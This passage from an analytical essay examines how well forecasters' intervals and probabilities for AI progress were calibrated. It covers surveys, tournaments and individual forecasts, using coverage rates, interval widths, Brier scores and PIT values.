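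The coverage rate for a single question is the share of respondents whose intervals contained one outcome. Narrow's four medians are the same as the survey's. If every respondent had submitted Narrow's intervals, coverage would have been 0% on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld and 100% on FrontierMath, however many people took part. The rates of 57.7% for revenue and 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified therefore don't prove that respondents were overconfident about the first or underconfident about the second.

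The FrontierMath rate also combines people who answered before o3's result was announced with people who answered afterward and could have seen it. By the end of 2024, o3's reported score of 24% had already passed the first group's median forecast. Separate coverage rates would show how many of the misses came from that group.

### What the coverage rates imply about width

Epoch AI doesn't report how wide the intervals were, and Binksmith and colleagues show the distributions of answers only in charts. Very different widths could have produced the same coverage. Suppose everyone's median on Cybench was 62, and 30% of respondents gave Narrow's interval, 55 to 69. If the other 70% gave 60 to 84, coverage would be 70% and the average width 21 points. If they gave 0 to 100 instead, coverage would still be 70%, but the average width would be 74 points.

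The published figures set a minimum width for some of the intervals, assuming that the people who gave intervals had the same median forecast as everyone else. At least half of these people had a Cybench median of 62 or lower, and 70% had an interval containing 82. At least 20% must therefore be in both groups. Their intervals contained both 82 and a value no higher than 62, so they were at least 20 points wide.

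By the same argument, at least 37% of the SWE-bench Verified intervals were 7.1 or more points wide, and at least 8% of the revenue intervals covered a factor of 1.9 or more. These minimums are too low to show whether the typical respondent was closer to Narrow or to Wide.

The survey also had a leaderboard, with scores from about −6 to 2, where higher was better. Epoch AI used the scores to compare people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the 2030 group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The analysis doesn't separate the scores into width and penalties for misses, so we can't tell from it whether either group was sharper.

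If the organisers published each person's quantiles and the date of each answer, a scorer could calculate the median width and the average interval score for every question. The scorer could also count how many of the seven results fell within each person's intervals. If the questions were independent, a calibrated person would capture three or fewer results about 3% of the time. Among 100 calibrated people, about three would do that badly by chance, so a much larger number would suggest overconfidence or a shared surprise.

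Even the medians can depend heavily on who answers. Groups of 8 to 15 people on Metaculus expected a score of 65.7% on FrontierMath, 25 points above the result. They expected 70.3% on Cybench, which was closer to the result than the survey's median.

### Carlini's intervals that can't all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) put about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030 to readers of a personal website. For half the questions, Carlini asked readers for the probability of an event, and for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) analysed the ranges the following February, before anyone could grade them.

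One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Each reader gave a range they claimed to be 90% sure of, and could have made it as wide as 0 to 100. No value was inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the readers had to be wrong whatever the result.

Anyone with a set of intervals can calculate their maximum possible coverage before the outcome is known. They can move up the scale from the bottom, adding one to a running count whenever an interval begins and subtracting one after it ends. The maximum possible coverage is the highest count divided by the number of intervals.

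Suppose five people give 90% intervals for the same quantity of 50 to 70, 60 to 80, 75 to 90, 85 to 95 and 92 to 99. No value lies in more than two of these intervals, so coverage can't be higher than 40%. Doubling the width of each interval around its centre would raise the maximum to 80%.

A single failed check is fairly weak evidence of poor calibration. Calibrated forecasters can all miss the same result occasionally, as long as their 90% intervals miss only 10% of the time on average. In the long run, half or more of a calibrated panel can miss on at most one question in five, because missing more often would push the panel's average miss rate above 10%.

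Carlini reports consistent overconfidence across the questions, which is much stronger evidence than the result for one programming question. But the analysis gives the maximum possible coverage only for that question, so readers can't calculate how far the group's average coverage must fall below 90%.

The check also can't identify who is overconfident, since someone with a narrow interval far from everyone else's may turn out to be right. It can't detect an error that everyone shares either. Narrow's intervals all lie inside Wide's, so the maximum possible coverage for the pair is 100% on every benchmark, yet Narrow missed three of the four results. Like the limit on disagreement in a calibrated panel's pooled variance, the check can show that people disagree too much for their stated certainty, but their agreement doesn't show that they are well calibrated.

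Polarised answers to yes/no questions allow a similar check. On one of Carlini's questions, most readers were very confident either that the event would happen or that it wouldn't. Suppose half of a group says 5% and the other half says 95%. Each person expects a Brier score of about 0.05, but the group's average will be about 0.45 whatever happens, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by all answering 50%.

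### Ranges that were too narrow from the start

Some of Carlini's readers probably gave forecasts that were already wrong. On the programming question, several set upper limits below 50%, although Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model could already beat half the participants in some contests. If the record can't fall, a scorer can flag such answers by checking whether an interval's upper limit is below the current record.

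The widths of readers' ranges varied enormously. On the value of the leading AI companies, at least a few readers were 90% sure of a range from $300 billion to $500 billion, while another answered $2 billion to $20 trillion. The narrower range spans 0.7 doublings and the wider one 13.3. The wider range is almost certain to contain the answer, but it would be of little use to an investor.

Carlini also noticed that readers who thought the cost of training a model could reach tens of billions of dollars gave much wider ranges than those confident it would stay below $1 billion. Part of this difference may come from measuring the ranges in dollars. Comparing widths in doublings would show whether the confident readers were really sharper.

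The questionnaire made some ranges look too sharp. Carlini capped the answers to one question at $3 trillion and later regretted it, because many readers put the 2030 figure at or above the cap. Anyone whose range would have extended past the cap had to submit a narrower one. A scorer should report how many intervals end at such a limit and exclude those intervals when averaging widths.

### Comparing central estimates

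Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Many of the comparisons use central estimates.

| Forecast | Central estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
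| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks using AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

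These errors show that many forecasts were centred too low, but not how certain the forecasters were. Narrow and Wide would rank equally on OSWorld if we compared just their medians, although only Wide's interval contained the result.

With enough questions, the errors in a forecaster's medians can show how wide the intervals should have been. If the medians miss by more than 15 points on a fifth of the questions, 80% intervals would typically need to extend about 15 points on each side. A scorer can use past errors this way to build a trend reference, but needs the forecaster's own intervals to judge whether they were too narrow.

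Checking forecasts before their target date exaggerates how one-sided the errors are. A benchmark record can rise but not fall, so a forecast for December can be proved too low in July but can't be proved too high until the end of the year. An October count of errors will therefore include a larger share of the forecasts that are too low than of those that are too high. A forecast of 32% is still too low when the record is already 94%. Forecasts for the end of 2025 aren't affected by this timing problem.

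Todd made formal forecasts as a member of LEAP's panel and reports that three were within the stated interval and two missed, both because progress was faster than expected. If these were 50% intervals, as is usual in LEAP, three hits out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would get. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer hits about a quarter of the time. Either way, five questions are too few to show whether Todd was well calibrated, especially since some of the three counted as hits were still open at the time.

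In one of those open forecasts, Todd expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 5 to 9 hours. That range is 0.85 doublings wide, or about three and a half months of progress if horizons double every four months.

Todd's explanation for the early errors shows why the width of the forecast interval matters. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to the earlier, slower trend, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. A forecaster who thinks two trends are equally likely can reasonably give a median between them, but the interval should be wide enough to include both. The median alone doesn't show whether the forecaster was unsure which trend would hold or was confident that progress would fall between them.

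A central estimate can also be either the most likely date or the median date. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, which Todd notes was earlier than their median. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If the median date is later than the most likely date, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect events to happen after the most likely date more than half the time.

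Forecasts about AI in mathematics show the difference between a central estimate and a probability. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Even if the solution is confirmed, a scorer couldn't tell from the median how badly the researchers' distributions had done, because it doesn't show how much probability they gave to such an early date. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which would get a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution is confirmed.

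### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to the actual results on four measures of AI progress.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
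|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are presumably probabilities of a result at least as high as the actual one, since the probability of any exact benchmark score would be tiny. If so, each figure is one minus a PIT value, and a calibrated group's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The superforecasters' 80% intervals would then have contained only the QuALITY result, while the experts' would have contained every result except the Olympiad one.

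Fisher's method combines the four figures by adding up their negative logarithms. The total is 10.4 for the superforecasters and 6.2 for the experts, compared with an average of 4 for calibrated forecasts. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would get a total of at least 10.4 about 0.8% of the time and at least 6.2 about 13% of the time. But MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad all reflect general progress in language models, so their results are correlated and the true chances are higher.

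These probabilities still don't distinguish a narrow forecast from one centred too low. Under a normal curve, a 9.3% chance of reaching the result means the median was 1.3 standard deviations below it. That is a miss of about 7 points if the standard deviation is 5 points, and about 26 if it is 20. The two forecasts have the same PIT value, but CRPS would penalize the wider one four times as much.

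The superforecasters did poorly on AI but were no worse overall. Across the resolved questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. An accuracy score averaged over bioweapons, energy and AI is therefore a poor guide to who forecasts AI well.

Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters gave a median forecast of $4.50 per kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, and experts gave $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

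The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple references, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours both references. The comparison still shows how much of the forecasters' accuracy a reader could have got from the simple references alone. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey has no such comparison.

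### Earlier contests

The pattern of low forecasts goes back to at least 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on benchmark scores. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was in the far right tail of their distributions.

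Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecasts and the MMLU result at the 66th. Sarma and colleagues describe Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated in these contests, and say the superforecasters on Hypermind, another forecasting site, underestimated the results the most. With so few benchmarks, this is better evidence about the centre of each forecast than about its spread.

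*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) draws on far more outcomes, from the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers. The PIT values for these questions were consistent with an even spread, which suggests good calibration. But the forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and numbers of research papers. These errors cancelled out when Prieto pooled the questions, as the errors of Hamill's three students did.

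The tournament's quartiles also show a problem with spread on benchmark questions. The intervals between them contained 31 of all 69 results, or 45%, close to the 50% that calibration requires, but only 10 of the 32 benchmark results. Progress was faster than the interval allowed on 15 benchmark questions and slower on seven, though two of those seven results fell outside the interval by 0.02 or less. Several questions concerned the same benchmark on different dates, so the 32 results are not all independent.

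Some of the benchmark forecasts were very sharp. For the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of recognising objects in images, the lower and upper quartiles were 57.32 and 57.61, less than a third of a point apart. The result was 58.70. Forecasters had apparently centred their forecasts on the existing record and given too little probability to a new paper beating it. Such a paper appeared about a month after the question closed.

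The AI forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A uniform forecast scores 0, and higher is better. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the uniform one. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that closed less than a year before their results and those that closed about two years before.

### Forecasts that include their widths

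Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave 20%, 50% and 80% quantiles, so the outer two form a 60% interval.

| Quantity | 20% | 50% | 80% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours | 1.4 doublings |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion | 2.3 doublings |
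| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 7% | 2.8 doublings |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | −10 points | +4 points | +8 points | 18 points |

These intervals aren't directly comparable with 80% intervals. If Cotra's revenue forecast is normal on a logarithmic scale, an 80% interval would be about 1.5 times as wide, measured in doublings, and cover nearly a twelvefold range. The revenue forecast also extends further above the median than below it, which a single width doesn't show.

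Among the three quantities measured in doublings, Cotra was most certain about the time horizon. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that this forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. The result could still fall inside the interval even if the median was too low. The upper end may be hard to score, because Cotra expected horizons near 40 hours to be too long for METR to measure accurately. The figure therefore describes the true horizon, not necessarily a result that METR would publish.

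Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder tasks. All ten forecasts are equally far from 50%. If AI can do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then, the average Brier score will be 0.16, which is what a calibrated forecaster would expect.

By August, AI had clearly achieved two of the easier tasks, solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and completing a Pokémon game. One of the harder forecasts, that AI would write a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science, had become ambiguous. AI had produced the mathematics, but people disagreed about whether it could write the paper unaided. Resolving that forecast as yes instead of no would worsen the average Brier score by 0.06, two-thirds of the gap between 0.16 and the 0.25 from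 always answering 50%.

### The records side by side

The final column lists what a scorer would still need to judge the spread of each set of forecasts.

| Record | Format | Coverage | Width | Proper score | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Median and optional 80% interval | 58 to 87%, depending on the question | Not reported | Leaderboard scores, without the formula in Epoch AI's analysis | Each person's quantiles and answer date |
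| Carlini's readers | 90% ranges and yes/no probabilities | At most 50% on one question | A few examples | None before resolution | Maximum possible coverage and typical width for every question |
| Todd's comparison | Mostly central estimates | Three of Todd's own five intervals, some still open | 5 to 9 hours for one forecast | None; it compares the direction and size of errors | Quantiles for each group |
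| 2022 tournament, AI questions | Probabilities of the actual results | Not reported in the summary | Not reported in the summary | Accuracy over all resolved questions, not AI alone | Quantiles and separate scores for the AI questions |
| Metaculus tournament, 2021–23 | Whole curves | 45% for 50% intervals, 31% on benchmarks | Quartiles for each question | Average log score of 0.701 | A correction for repeated benchmarks |
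| Cotra's forecasts for 2026 | 20%, 50% and 80% quantiles, and yes/no probabilities | Not yet known | 1.4 to 2.8 doublings, or 18 points | Not yet known | Final results |
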